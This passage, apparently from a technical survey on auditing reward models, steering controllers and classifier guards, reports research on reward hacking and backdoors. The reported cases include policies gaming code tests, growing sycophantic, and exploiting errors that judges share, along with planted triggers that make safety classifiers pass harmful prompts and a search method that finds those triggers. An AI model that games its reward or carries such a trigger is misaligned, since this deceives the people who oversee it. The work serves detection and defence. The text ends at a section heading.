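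An easier test is to split an existing benchmark by the feature in question, which requires no new answers. Shinoda and colleagues report that the reward model FsfairX ranked 95.1% of pairs correctly when the better answer was the longer one and 77.9% when it was the shorter one. A difference in difficulty probably isn't the main reason for this gap, because GRM, a smaller reward model, scored 89.9% and 89.3% on the same two groups. They also found that a reward model's average benchmark accuracy did not track the quality of policies trained on its preferences. Their most accurate reward model, with 70 billion parameters, often produced worse policies than much smaller ones whose biases they had reduced.

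Paired tests only cover features that someone has thought to test. An edit also rarely changes just one feature. For example, adding even a short expression of doubt makes the answer longer.

### Automated discovery

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to propose the features. It reads a prompt and two answers, along with the information about which one the reward model scored higher, and describes in words what might have earned the higher score. For the pharmacy, a proposal might be "uses words such as 'may' and 'possibly'". The system then checks each proposal in both directions:

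1. A rewriting model adds the behavior to the lower-scoring answer, and the score should rise.
2. It removes the behavior from the higher-scoring answer, and the score should fall.

Proposals that pass both checks serve as good examples for further training of the explainer, and an equal number that fail at least one serve as bad examples. The explainer can then make better proposals for new pairs without rewriting anything, although an auditor should still run the checks.

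With FsfairX as the reward model, this raised the share of proposals that passed both checks from 32% to 48% for the smallest explainer. The share was 36% for GPT-4o, which had written the examples for the explainer's initial training. The best results on two other reward models were 41% and 45%. If rewriting moved scores up or down at random, about 25% of proposals would pass both checks, so the explainer is clearly doing better than chance. But more than half of its proposals still fail, so for an auditor they are leads to investigate.

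A proposed behavior that passes isn't necessarily a flaw, because some behaviors, such as giving the correct dose, should raise the score. He et al. therefore add a filter that keeps only behaviors that seem unrelated to quality. They insert those behaviors into rejected answers and retrain the reward model to keep ranking these answers lower. The filter depends on someone's judgment of what quality is. The explainer also works from existing pairs of answers, so it can't propose a behavior that appears in none of them, though a heavily optimized policy may produce one.

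### Adversarial search

Another approach is to let a policy exploit the reward model during the audit and train a detector to recognize the exploits. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) calls the exploiting policy the Hacker. The detector is a small classifier whose input is the reward model's activations from the layer just before the score, rather than the answer's text. It outputs A, the estimated probability that the answer is genuinely good.

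In the first stage, the reward model stays frozen while the other two train against each other:

1. The Hacker answers prompts from a preference dataset, where each prompt already has a preferred and a rejected answer.
2. A scoring rule selects the Hacker's answers that look like exploits.
3. The detector learns to tell these from the preferred answers, whose quality the researchers have checked with separate measures for each task.
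4. The Hacker learns to earn high scores while keeping A high, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original way of writing.
5. The two continue in turns, and the detector also practices on older exploits that it once missed.

The scoring rule in the second step is

S = (1 − C) · G

G is the amount by which the Hacker's answer outscores the preferred one, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. If the Hacker's answer doesn't outscore the preferred one, G is 0. C is the cosine similarity, in the reward model's activations, between the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one and the direction from the rejected answer to the Hacker's.

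Suppose the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred answer 3 and the Hacker's answer 6. Then G = (6 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1.5. If C is 0.9, the Hacker's answer improves on the rejected one in much the same way as the preferred answer does, and S is 0.15. If C is 0.2, the high score must have come from something else, and S is 1.2. In practice, G accounts for most of the rule's effect. With G alone, the final rate of code gaming (passing visible tests without solving the problem) was 21.7%, compared with 18.4% for the full rule.

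In the second stage, the detector is frozen and a fresh policy trains on a reduced reward:

R_gated = R · A^γ

With γ = 2, an answer with A = 0.9 keeps 81% of its reward and one with A = 0.2 keeps 4%. The scores must be positive, because multiplying a negative score by a fraction would raise it.

These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | Average of several reward models | Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | With the detector |
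|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 49.8% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness | 44.8 | 79.2 | 66.9 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Code gaming | 3.8% | 56.9% | 40.6% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Coding problems solved | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.5% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

The detector removed nearly all of the added sycophancy with almost no loss of helpfulness. Code gaming was still almost five times as common as before training.

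The scores alone could not have separated the exploits from the genuine answers, because among high-scoring answers the genuine ones averaged 0.91 and the exploits 0.89. The detector gave the genuine answers an average probability of 0.89 and the exploits 0.21. GPT-4, which read the text, gave 0.78 and 0.34. In one sample of high-scoring answers to coding tasks, Beigi and colleagues found 303 exploits and only 2 genuine solutions, so a person who read a handful would have noticed a problem.

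The detector's accuracy is less certain. Beigi and colleagues report that it wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of genuine answers and missed 5% to 9% of exploits. They also report an average AUC of 0.82, meaning it ranked a genuine answer above an exploit 82% of the time. The reported error rates would imply an AUC of at least 0.87, so the two results must come from different sets of answers, and the first set was easier.

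The detector also transfers poorly to new kinds of exploit. When it was transferred between code gaming and the other two problems studied (sycophancy and excessive length), its AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing. The detector is itself a learned controller, so it has to be checked too.

| Audit | What the auditor needs | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired tests | Scores and a list of features | Whether a known feature changes the score | Features nobody thought of |
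| Automated discovery | Scores, and models that propose features and rewrite answers | Features that differ between existing answers | Behavior that appears only under optimization |
| Adversarial search | The reward model's activations, and enough compute to train a policy | Exploits that the Hacker reaches | Exploits it doesn't reach, and flaws that resemble real preferences |

Paired tests are a sensible first step because they require few resources and give the clearest results. Anything the other two methods reveal can then become a new paired test.

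### What disagreement between reward models misses

If several reward models score an answer very differently, at least one of them must be wrong. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, showed that such disagreement can reveal errors that a held-out test misses. They trained 25 reward models for each task and size, varying only the random seeds. All 25 had almost the same accuracy on held-out pairs. Yet two models from different pretraining runs chose different answers from the same 16 candidates more than half the time, for both summaries and dialogue.

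Averaging five such reward models also helped. In best-of-n selection of summaries, the selected ones beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% with a single reward model.

However, the models may share an error. Write each model's error as c + u_j, where c is common to all of them and u_j is model j's own. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show that for J models with independent u_j,

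variance of the averaged error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J · Var(u)

The shared error c doesn't appear in the second formula. Adding models reduces the error from u but not the error from c, which a policy can still exploit.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that c cannot be calculated from the scores alone. Suppose every reward model gives hedged answers 2 points too many. The scores would be the same if hedged answers really were 2 points better and every model were right. Only outside evidence about quality can distinguish the two cases.

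In experiments, policies exploited errors that reward models or evaluators shared. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy against an ensemble of five reward models, and about 50% of its dialogue answers were formatted as lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward from a group of evaluators kept rising while accuracy on math problems fell, because most of the evaluators endorsed the same bad reasoning.

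An auditor can estimate how much independent evidence a group provides. If any two models' errors have a correlation of ρ, then J models are worth

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Afrin and Shihab measured about 1.5 for a group of four, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1.8. But measuring an error requires a standard of quality, and they used another learned judge for this. Any noise in that judge's scores looks like an error that all the models share, so the true number may be higher than 1.5. When they compared two such judges, the rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. For open-ended answers, then, a held-out judge may be no better a standard than the models under test. Human ratings and checks by ordinary software are slower or narrower, but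 their errors are less likely to match those of the reward models.

### A reward model that passes and still favors the biased answers

The hardest case for paired tests is a reward model that is working properly. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) studied a target model whose better answers also tended to repeat the word "AI" needlessly. They prepared the target this way on purpose, and nobody knows whether ordinary training ever produces the same pattern.

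The first test, on 1,000 prompts, had four independent reward models compare two similar answers that differed mainly in the keyword. All four passed, preferring the answer with the keyword in only 13% to 30% of pairs. But when the same reward models picked the best of n answers from the target model, the keyword became more common as n rose.

The scores from one of them, Skywork-Reward, show why. In the paired test, the keyword lowered the average score by 4.5 points. Among the target's own answers, those with the keyword scored 31 points higher on average than those without it, because they were much better in other ways. The paired test correctly measured the keyword's effect alone, but best-of-n selects whole answers. When Hahm and colleagues made the two kinds of answer equally good, the keyword no longer became more common.

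Human labels don't solve this problem. In a survey of about 1,000 prompts, the keyword appeared in the best answer but not the worst in 36% of cases, and in the worst but not the best in 1.3%. A reward model trained on such choices learns to favor the keyword itself. Hahm and colleagues trained one on AI-labeled pairs, and it preferred the keyword in 77% of paired tests. With this reward model, best-of-16 sampling raised the share of answers with the keyword from 20% to 60%, and reinforcement learning raised it to nearly 100%. They got similar results from best-of-n sampling with other biases, including the promotion of particular brands.

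WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, made the problem worse and preferred the keyword in 97% of paired tests. This fits the formulas above, since averaging removes the differences between the models and leaves what they share.

Hahm and colleagues also propose a way to detect the pattern. It samples 512 answers to a prompt and checks whether they form two separate clusters, with one scoring higher than the other. The method flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the prepared target but only 2 of 200 for an ordinary model, so it might serve as a warning about a model as a whole. It is much less reliable at finding the prompts that bring out the behavior. Of the prompts it flagged, 56% were false alarms, and it missed 44% of those it should have caught. (Hahm and colleagues call the 56% a false-positive rate. As a share of all the harmless prompts, it works out at about 17%.)

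An auditor therefore has to test the reward model together with the target it will train. The pharmacy's auditor could sample 64 answers to each of several hundred customer questions, let the reward model pick the best of 1, 4, 16 and 64, and count how often each brand appears. If one brand becomes steadily more common as the number of candidates grows, the auditor can run a paired test on that brand to find the cause. A higher score for the brand name itself points to the reward model. If the name makes no difference, the assistant probably mentions that brand more often in its better answers, and replacing the reward model won't help.

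### When the score trains a steering controller

Any score that trains a steering controller needs the same tests, whether it comes from a reward model, a judge model or an automated search. A controller that tries several vectors and keeps the best one is doing best-of-n selection, so the same arithmetic applies. The auditor should run the paired tests on steered answers as well as ordinary ones, because strong steering can produce text unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

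If the judge is a closed commercial model, as GPT-4o mini was for HyperSteer, the auditor can't train a detector on the judge's activations. The auditor can still run paired tests and automated discovery, or train a controller against the judge and have people read the highest-scoring answers.

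## Can a controller learn to exploit its own training score?

A controller that learns from a score can exploit the judge's errors, as policies do with reward models. It can also raise its score by changing the cases it will face later. Suppose the pharmacy scores its steering controller on the share of chats that end with a satisfied customer, and each month keeps whichever version scored best. Under one version, the assistant answers complicated questions so badly that the people who ask them stop using it. The next month's questions are easier, so the version's score rises and the pharmacy keeps it, although the answers haven't improved.

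*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) named the effect in which a model's outputs change the distribution of its later inputs. The effect can be harmless or even intended, as when a collision warning prevents collisions and leaves fewer to predict. It becomes a problem when training rewards a model for causing a shift that nobody wanted. Two small tests show that whether this happens depends on the training method as well as the score.

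### A bad prediction that pays off later

In the first test, a model predicts two random numbers, A and B, at every step, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. But whenever the model predicts more than 0.5 for B, the next A is exactly zero, which makes it easy to predict. If A otherwise has variance σ² and B has variance 1, the expected loss per step is

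predicting zero for both: σ² + 1

predicting just over 0.5 for B: 0 + 1 + 0.5² = 1.25

The bad prediction therefore pays in the long run whenever σ² is above 0.25.

Ordinary gradient descent doesn't learn this trick. The gradient measures only how the current error depends on the current prediction, and it pushes the prediction for B back toward zero. It leaves out the benefit because that comes one step later.

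Population-based training leaves the loss function unchanged but adds an outer loop, as meta-training does for learned optimizers. It runs many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, ranks them by their latest loss. It replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. A learner that happens to predict more than 0.5 for B has an A that is easy to predict, so it ranks high and the outer loop copies it.

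The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Its rewards are:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point on the current move and loses a full point on the next. An agent that counts only its current reward should defect every time. An agent that mostly cooperates fails the test, because cooperating here means giving up some of the present score to improve later conditions.

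Learners almost always passed both tests when trained with ordinary gradient methods and no outer loop, but they often failed with population-based training. Larger populations made failure more likely because they more often contain an outlier for the outer loop to copy. Shorter intervals also made failure more likely because they give the outer loop more chances to copy an outlier.

One reason is that the outer loop compares results over several steps. But this can't explain why population-based training also failed with an interval of a single step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop also picks up a correlation: an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago, which makes its current reward higher. To check this, they tried Q-learning, which here keeps an average of the rewards that followed each action. They used no outer loop and gave future rewards no weight,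 yet 10 of 30 runs failed. Because the agent mostly repeats itself, its average for cooperating comes mainly from the 0 in the table, and its average for defecting mainly from the −1/2. These failures required a special starting point, which included an invented memory of a bad result from defecting. Without that starting point, the agents always learned to defect.

An auditor therefore can't clear a controller just because its training code ignores future rewards.

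### Rotating the learners

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner accepts a loss now to make the next step easier, the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next. With context swapping, the results of both tests were close to those without an outer loop, and no Q-learning run failed. In the worst case, with ten learners and an interval of one step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

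Rotation did not help in a simulated news service, where a recommender predicts which of ten types of article a user will click. Showing an article increases that kind of user's interest in the topic, and users who like what they see come back more often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made the mix of users change faster and their interests change faster and further. This extra shift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, so a test on a weak controller could miss it.

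Krueger and colleagues consider rotation unsuitable for this setting because the copies of the environment diverge, so the best recommendation in one is no longer the best in another. A company that rotated controllers between real groups of customers would probably have the same problem.

The researchers built drift into the simulated users, so they would have drifted under any recommender. The evidence that training increased the drift comes from comparing runs with and without the outer loop, using matched random seeds. An auditor of a live system needs a similar comparison because customers change for many reasons.

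Another check is to score the controller on cases recorded before it went into use. In the first test with σ² = 1, a model that predicts zero has a loss of 2. The trick reduces the loss to 1.25 in live use, but on a recorded sequence it gives 2.25, which is worse than predicting zero, because a recorded A doesn't become easier to predict. Recorded cases are less useful for long conversations, in which a customer's second message depends on the first answer.

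### Success on a new task, failure with a new exploit

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, used an outer loop to choose a reward function. Here the controller is a reward function with 12 adjustable numbers, and the target is an agent that learns to solve puzzles with keys and doors in a simple grid world. The agent has four artificial "needs". Seeing a new view relieves one, picking something up another, dropping it a third, and opening or closing a door (or opening a box) the fourth. Each need has a weight w, an amount of relief and a rate at which it grows back. With h for the current level of each need, the agent's bonus at each step is the fall in

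V = Σ w·h²

The agent receives this bonus on top of the reward for solving the puzzle.

Two search methods, random search and a more sophisticated one called CMA-ES, each tried 120 such rewards. For each reward, new agents trained on two puzzles, and the reward's score was their average success rate throughout training. The top three rewards from each method then went through a second round with new random seeds. All three CMA-ES finalists did worse, with the leader falling from 0.707 to 0.587, while all three random-search finalists improved. The CMA-ES declines may have occurred because picking the highest of many noisy scores partly selects for luck, though this doesn't explain why the random-search finalists improved.

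Metoyer preregistered the study by posting the code, the rule for choosing winners and the main follow-up tests in a public repository before the search began. Preregistration is especially valuable in a study of selection because it prevents the researcher from choosing a flattering test afterward.

The winning rewards then faced a puzzle that had played no part in the search:

| Reward during training | Average success | Agents that solved the puzzle |
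|---|---|---|
| Puzzle reward only | 0.004 | 0 of 20 |
| Bonus for novelty | 0.064 | 0 of 20 |
| Winner of random search | 0.298 | 0 of 20 |
| Winner of CMA-ES | 0.457 | 4 of 20 |
| Earlier hand-designed bonus, tied to the key and the locked door | 0.768 | 20 of 20 |

The CMA-ES winner clearly transferred, although a bonus built with knowledge of the puzzle did much better.

For the next test, Metoyer trained new agents with the CMA-ES reward on one of the original puzzles and added an action that sets every need to zero for free. All needs start at 0.5, so using this action at once pays

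0.5² × (0.554 + 0.632 + 0.966 + 0.406) ≈ 0.64

This is also the largest total bonus an agent can receive in an episode. Because the number is positive, the preregistered prediction was that learning would collapse, and it did. Average success fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and only 4 of 20 agents solved the puzzle, compared with all 20 without the extra action. Agents trained with no bonus had averaged 0.286 on the same puzzle, so the searched bonus was now worse than no bonus.

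Meanwhile, the average bonus per episode rose from 0.592 to 0.637, so a developer who watched only the bonus would have seen a slight improvement. Late in training, the agents used the free action on 7.9% of steps, less often than if they had chosen among their seven actions at random, so its frequency would also have been a poor warning sign.

The held-out puzzle had a new layout but offered no new way to collect the bonus, so success on it gave no evidence about the free action. Transfer to new tasks and resistance to new exploits therefore need separate tests. Metoyer sensibly recommends including foreseeable exploits in the search, but an auditor should hold some back, because an exploit used to choose the controller can no longer test how the controller handles unfamiliar ones.

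The study covers only one held-out puzzle, and it tests only one reward with one exploit, on a single puzzle. The prediction was also unusually easy to make, because anyone can do the sum for a reward with 12 numbers, and no such sum exists for a large neural network.

### Steering controllers that learn from rewards

At Google, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, trained a "metacontroller" to write to another model's activations. The target had learned to predict the actions of expert agents in a grid world or of a simulated four-legged robot. Each task was to visit colored locations in a given order. Training had two stages, and the target stayed frozen in both:

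1. The metacontroller learned to help the target predict the experts' actions. It reads the activations e at a middle layer and outputs a matrix U, and the software replaces e with e + Ue. A learned switch keeps the same U in place for many steps, typically until the agent heads for its next location. This stage involved no reward.
2. A new network learned by reinforcement to choose the internal codes from which the metacontroller builds U. It earned a single reward if the agent completed the entire sequence and nothing otherwise.

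On new and longer sequences, the target alone succeeded about once in a million attempts, so ordinary reinforcement learning had almost no successes to learn from and failed. Training the choice of codes instead produced a high success rate.

Kobayashi and colleagues report no exploitation of the reward. There was little to exploit, since the simulator itself checks whether the agent reached the right places. But the second stage rewards only the outcome, so exploiting a flaw in that check would have earned full reward. The method's main strength is that it explores by trying whole stretches of behavior, but this might also lead it to an exploit that takes a long series of correct actions, which ordinary training would almost never find. No one has tested this. The risk would matter most if developers applied the method to language models, with a judge's verdict as the reward.

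Policy Gradient Steering, by Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, turns a reward into one fixed steering vector. The frozen target first plays some games or solves some tasks, and a temporary reward scores what it did. The vector is then

v = average of (G − b) · ∇_h log π(a | o)

Here G is the reward that followed action a, b is the usual reward in that situation, and the gradient gives the change in the activations h that would make the action more likely after observation o. Actions that led to more reward than usual thus pull the vector toward themselves. A second formula sets the strength:

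α = √( 2ε / (vᵀFv) )

F measures how strongly changes in the activations affect the choice of action, and ε limits how far the steered choices may differ from the original ones on average.

In simulated football, the researchers rewarded one team for completed passes. These rose from 6.0 to 29.8 per match, but attempted passes rose from 12.8 to 64.0, so the completion rate stayed at about 47%. The average goal difference fell from +0.2 to −0.4, but it varied too much between matches to show that the team had become worse. This was a success if the operator only wanted more passing. But if the reward was meant to measure good play, it was a poor proxy, and the vector raised it without any sign of better results.

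Poupart and colleagues report no exploitation either, and they advise reading such gains together with side effects and match results. Their method has some protection against exploitation because it takes one gradient step from a fixed set of recordings, which mainly strengthens behavior that the recordings contain, and because ε limits the change. A developer who repeated the process many times, recording the steered target each time, would lose much of that protection.

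In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, the steering agent practices on intermediate states that earlier attempts reached, and part of it learns to rank states by how much they need an intervention. If the agent steered those attempts, its behavior affects its own later training cases. An auditor can look for this effect by checking whether the states become easier as training goes on.

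### Reward hacking or a shared error?

A controller can get high marks for bad answers without having learned to exploit anything. HyperSteer, for example, learned from GPT-4o mini's answers, and the same model graded it. Suppose that model wrongly treats "formal" as meaning "in long sentences". The controller would learn from the training answers to steer toward long sentences, and the judge would approve of them because it makes the same error.

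*Preference Leakage* (2025) measures how much a judge favors models trained on data from itself or a related model. The average leakage score was 23.6% when the same model wrote the data and judged the results, 8.9% when the two models were from the same series, and 2.8% when they were from different series. The score was still 19.3% when the data came from a model derived from the judge. Even a slight bias toward GPT-4o mini's style could explain HyperSteer's narrow lead over a written prompt on familiar instructions.

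The controller in *Control Reinforcement Learning* comes closer to exploiting its score, because it was trained directly on one. The same refusal classifier provided the reward and scored the test on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Refusals rose from 41.5% to 49.1%, and the paper acknowledges that part of this gain reflects optimization against the classifier. But simply strengthening whichever internal feature was already most active gave 48.0%, so most of the gain didn't depend on learning which feature to choose. Only a different judge could show whether the extra refusals were real.

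The same paper provides a clearer case with the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. Steering raised the score by 3.3 points, but much of the improvement came from eliminating replies that weren't one of the four permitted letters. With both models restricted to those letters, the steered model scored 55.55% and the unsteered one 55.19%. Producing valid replies is useful, but it would be a mistake to read the 3.3-point gain as a gain in knowledge.

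An auditor can compare the steered answers with the training answers to tell hacking from a shared error. If needless hedging appears in 30% of both, the controller probably learned it from the training answers, and the developer should replace them. If hedging rises to 90% of the steered answers after training on a score, the score is the more likely cause.

### Checks that the training score can't provide

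Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, used reinforcement to train two sets of steering vectors for an image generator. One set was rewarded for scoring well on PickScore, a model of human preferences, and the other for images that accurately displayed requested text. Both achieved slightly larger reward gains than existing models whose weights other developers had trained for the same rewards. In a study with 25 raters and 50 prompts per comparison, people preferred the steered images to the originals 62% of the time for PickScore and 65% for text, so the higher scores reflected a difference that people could see.

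Meral and colleagues also fitted vectors to imitate a PickScore-trained model. These vectors did well with two other preference models and won 64% of human comparisons with the original generator. But they roughly halved the diversity of images for the same prompt and cut color variation by almost half. Raters who compare one pair of images at a time can't see a loss of diversity.

The change in color might have been a shortcut to a higher PickScore. But recoloring the original images to match those of the PickScore-trained model produced only 8% of that model's gain. Auditors can test many suspected shortcuts by applying each one alone and measuring how much it raises the score.

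For a steering controller, the main checks are:

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Second judge | Gains that only the training judge recognizes | Errors that both judges share |
| Human ratings | Answers that score well but read badly | Faults that need expertise or many answers to see |
| Recorded cases | Gains from making later cases easier | Exploitation of the judge |
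| Exploit absent from training | Whether the controller uses a new loophole | Loopholes that nobody has thought of |

The second judge should come from a different model family and play no part in writing training answers, tuning settings or choosing the final version. If a developer keeps whichever version the second judge scores highest, that judge becomes part of the outer loop.

Human raters should see several answers from the same controller side by side, so they can notice when every answer follows one pattern. In the pharmacy, a pharmacist should also check the doses, because other raters might favor answers containing "may" and "possibly" as readily as the judge did.

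An auditor can introduce a new loophole in two ways. The simpler is to add a harmless one to a test of the finished controller, for example by using a judge that gives full marks to any answer containing a certain phrase. If the controller is no longer learning and can't see the marks, it can't discover the loophole, so a pass shows only that it doesn't already produce the phrase. The other way is to continue training a copy with the loophole in place and have an independent judge grade the answers with the phrase removed. If the training score rises while the independent grade falls, the training method teaches exploitation when a loophole is available. Metoyer's test took the second approach, training new agents with the free action available from the start, and a trial on finished agents might have found nothing wrong.

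## How are errors and planted triggers found in a classifier guard?

A classifier guard is easier to audit than a steering controller because each verdict is either right or wrong. The guard can err by flagging a harmless case or by missing a harmful one, and an auditor needs to know the rate of each error.

### Errors that nobody planted

Overall accuracy can hide very different failures. *Jev-Guard* (2026) reports that a guard for AI agents was right in 91.8% of cases, but its errors depended heavily on the subject:

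| Subject | Accuracy | Harmless cases flagged | Harmful cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 85.2% | 54.3% | 1.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 93.8% | 3.2% | 21.2% |
| Privacy | 82.9% | 28.1% | 10.9% |

These rates imply that only about a quarter of the content cases were harmless, so the guard could flag over half of those harmless cases and still be right 85% of the time. Nearly all messages to the pharmacy are harmless. If they resembled the benchmark's harmless cases, the guard would flag about half of them.

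Errors also vary by language. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested the Qwen team's guard and another multilingual guard, PolyGuard, on hate speech in eleven languages. The harmful cases contained no slurs or profanity. The harmless ones deliberately resembled hate, for example by quoting abuse in order to condemn it. Four of the languages show the range:

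| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmful missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: harmful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 65.4% | 5.5% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Both guards are meant to judge requests to a chatbot, and Sabadin and colleagues point out that moderating hate speech is outside that task. The differences between languages are therefore more informative than the rates themselves. Both guards flagged hateful and non-hateful cases less often in Hindi, so an auditor who looked only at false positives would wrongly conclude that they treated Hindi speakers best. The Hindi cases were readable, since individual native speakers averaged 92% accuracy across both kinds.

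A larger guard may not help speakers of the languages it handles worst. Increasing the Qwen guard from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters raised its average AUC from 0.65 to 0.81 in nine of the languages. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54, barely better than guessing.

A guard's measured error rates will differ somewhat between languages by chance. If its true error rate is 10% in each of ten languages and the auditor tries 100 cases in each, the best and worst results will differ by about 9 points on average. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that an auditor needs about 200 cases per language to have an 80% chance of detecting one language that is 10 points worse. That number applies separately to harmful and harmless cases.

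A guard's accuracy can depend on the language of its policy as well as the language of the conversation. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on dialogues in ten African languages, built from questions that local experts had written. On F1, a score out of 100 that falls with both false alarms and misses, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-120B scored 95.1 when everything was in English, 81.5 when only the dialogue was in an African language, and 52.0 when the policy was translated too. A smaller guard, DynaGuard-8B, did better with the translated policy (75.4) than with the English one (67.8), so an operator can't assume that either choice is safer. Google Translate produced the translations, and native speakers checked samples in only four of the languages, so some of the losses may come from bad translation.

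A classifier guard can miss more violations when it faces a new kind of threat, even if its false-positive rate stays the same. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama-Guard-3-8B missed 15% of a curated set of violations but 46% of the malicious instructions in AgentDojo, a test for AI agents. It blocked about 10% of harmless cases in both. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) reports that Google's ShieldGemma-27B flagged 6% of misinformation prompts in English and none in Igbo. Since the guard did so poorly even in English, the main problem was the subject, misinformation, and testing more languages would not have explained the misses.

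### Does the guard apply the policy it receives?

Some guards read a policy written by the operator, so the auditor has to check that their verdicts depend on it. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested this on conversations that broke a rule, by deleting only that rule from the policy and asking for a new verdict, which should now be "safe". Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a specialized guard, did so in only 36%, apparently because it judged many conversations by a general idea of harm learned in training.

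Li and colleagues also shuffled the order of the rules, which should make no difference, but DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%. Both tests need only query access. The pharmacy's auditor could delete the rule "do not recommend a brand" and see whether the guard still blocks brand recommendations.

Long policies with exceptions are harder still. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1,000 conversations from ten subject areas and asked which rules each one broke. gpt-oss-safeguard-120B found exactly the right set in 38.6% of cases when the rules were independent, 2.0% when some rules modified others, and 0.2% when the policy also used invented concepts. When software presented one rule at a time with the relevant context, the results were 46.5%, 42.3% and 8.0% respectively. Most of the difficulty with exceptions therefore came from combining rules, while unfamiliar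 concepts remained hard even when rules were presented separately. Exact matching is a strict standard, because the average conversation broke five to seven rules and one mistake made the whole answer wrong, so a guard that only has to decide whether to block would do better.

Operators often send uncertain verdicts to a human reviewer, which works only if the guard tends to be less confident when it is wrong. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard was among the most accurate guards on held-out benchmarks but was often wrong with over 90% confidence. Adding a second model to predict the guard's mistakes doesn't fully solve this. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested such predictors on 13 datasets they weren't trained on, and even the best one's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 20 points on average. An auditor should count confident errors separately, since no reviewer will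 see them.

The benchmark can also be wrong. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that an English benchmark labeled many harmless prompts as harmful, which made the guard's miss rate look higher than it was. A guard's developers benefit from this explanation, so an independent auditor should read a sample of the apparent misses before accepting either the original or the corrected miss rate.

### Searching for a trigger

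These tests would reveal a planted trigger only by luck. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for methods that search for such triggers. It contains about 800 language models with planted backdoors, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and matched clean models trained without the poisoned examples. Some of the models work as safety classifiers that answer "safe" or "unsafe", and the trigger makes them call harmful prompts safe.

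The auditor in this benchmark has the suspect model's weights and knows what behavior to look for. The auditor has no training data, no clean version of the model and no information about the trigger, including whether there is one. The matched clean models let the researchers check for false alarms.

The most successful method, token look-up, is very simple. For a classifier it works like this:

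1. Collect about 24,000 candidate strings. Hughes and colleagues used random tokens from the model's vocabulary and added the planted trigger.
2. Insert each candidate into about 150 harmful prompts.
3. Count how often the classifier answers "safe".
4. Rank the candidates by that share.

Classifiers built on models with 1, 12 and 70 billion parameters labeled 83% to 100% of the harmful prompts "safe" when the trigger was added. No candidate stood out like this in the matched clean models. Across all backdoor types in the experiment, the trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17.

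An auditor should expect some candidates to look suspicious by chance. Suppose a clean guard misses 10% of harmful prompts, and treat the verdicts as independent. With 150 prompts, the standard deviation of the measured share is

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 150) ≈ 2.4 percentage points

The highest of 24,000 such results would be about four standard deviations above the average, or roughly 20%. Only a top score well above that, such as 83%, is suspicious.

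The method has two advantages that a real auditor would lack. The candidate list includes the trigger, and the search inserts candidates at the position used in the backdoor's training. The Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random list of 24,000 would contain a particular token less than a fifth of the time. Trying the whole vocabulary would take about 19 million verdicts instead of 3.6 million, which is feasible for a small guard. There are about 16 billion pairs of tokens, so finding longer triggers requires another way to narrow the list. A trigger that is a topic or a style of writing may not match any candidate.

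### Why gradient search finds the wrong strings

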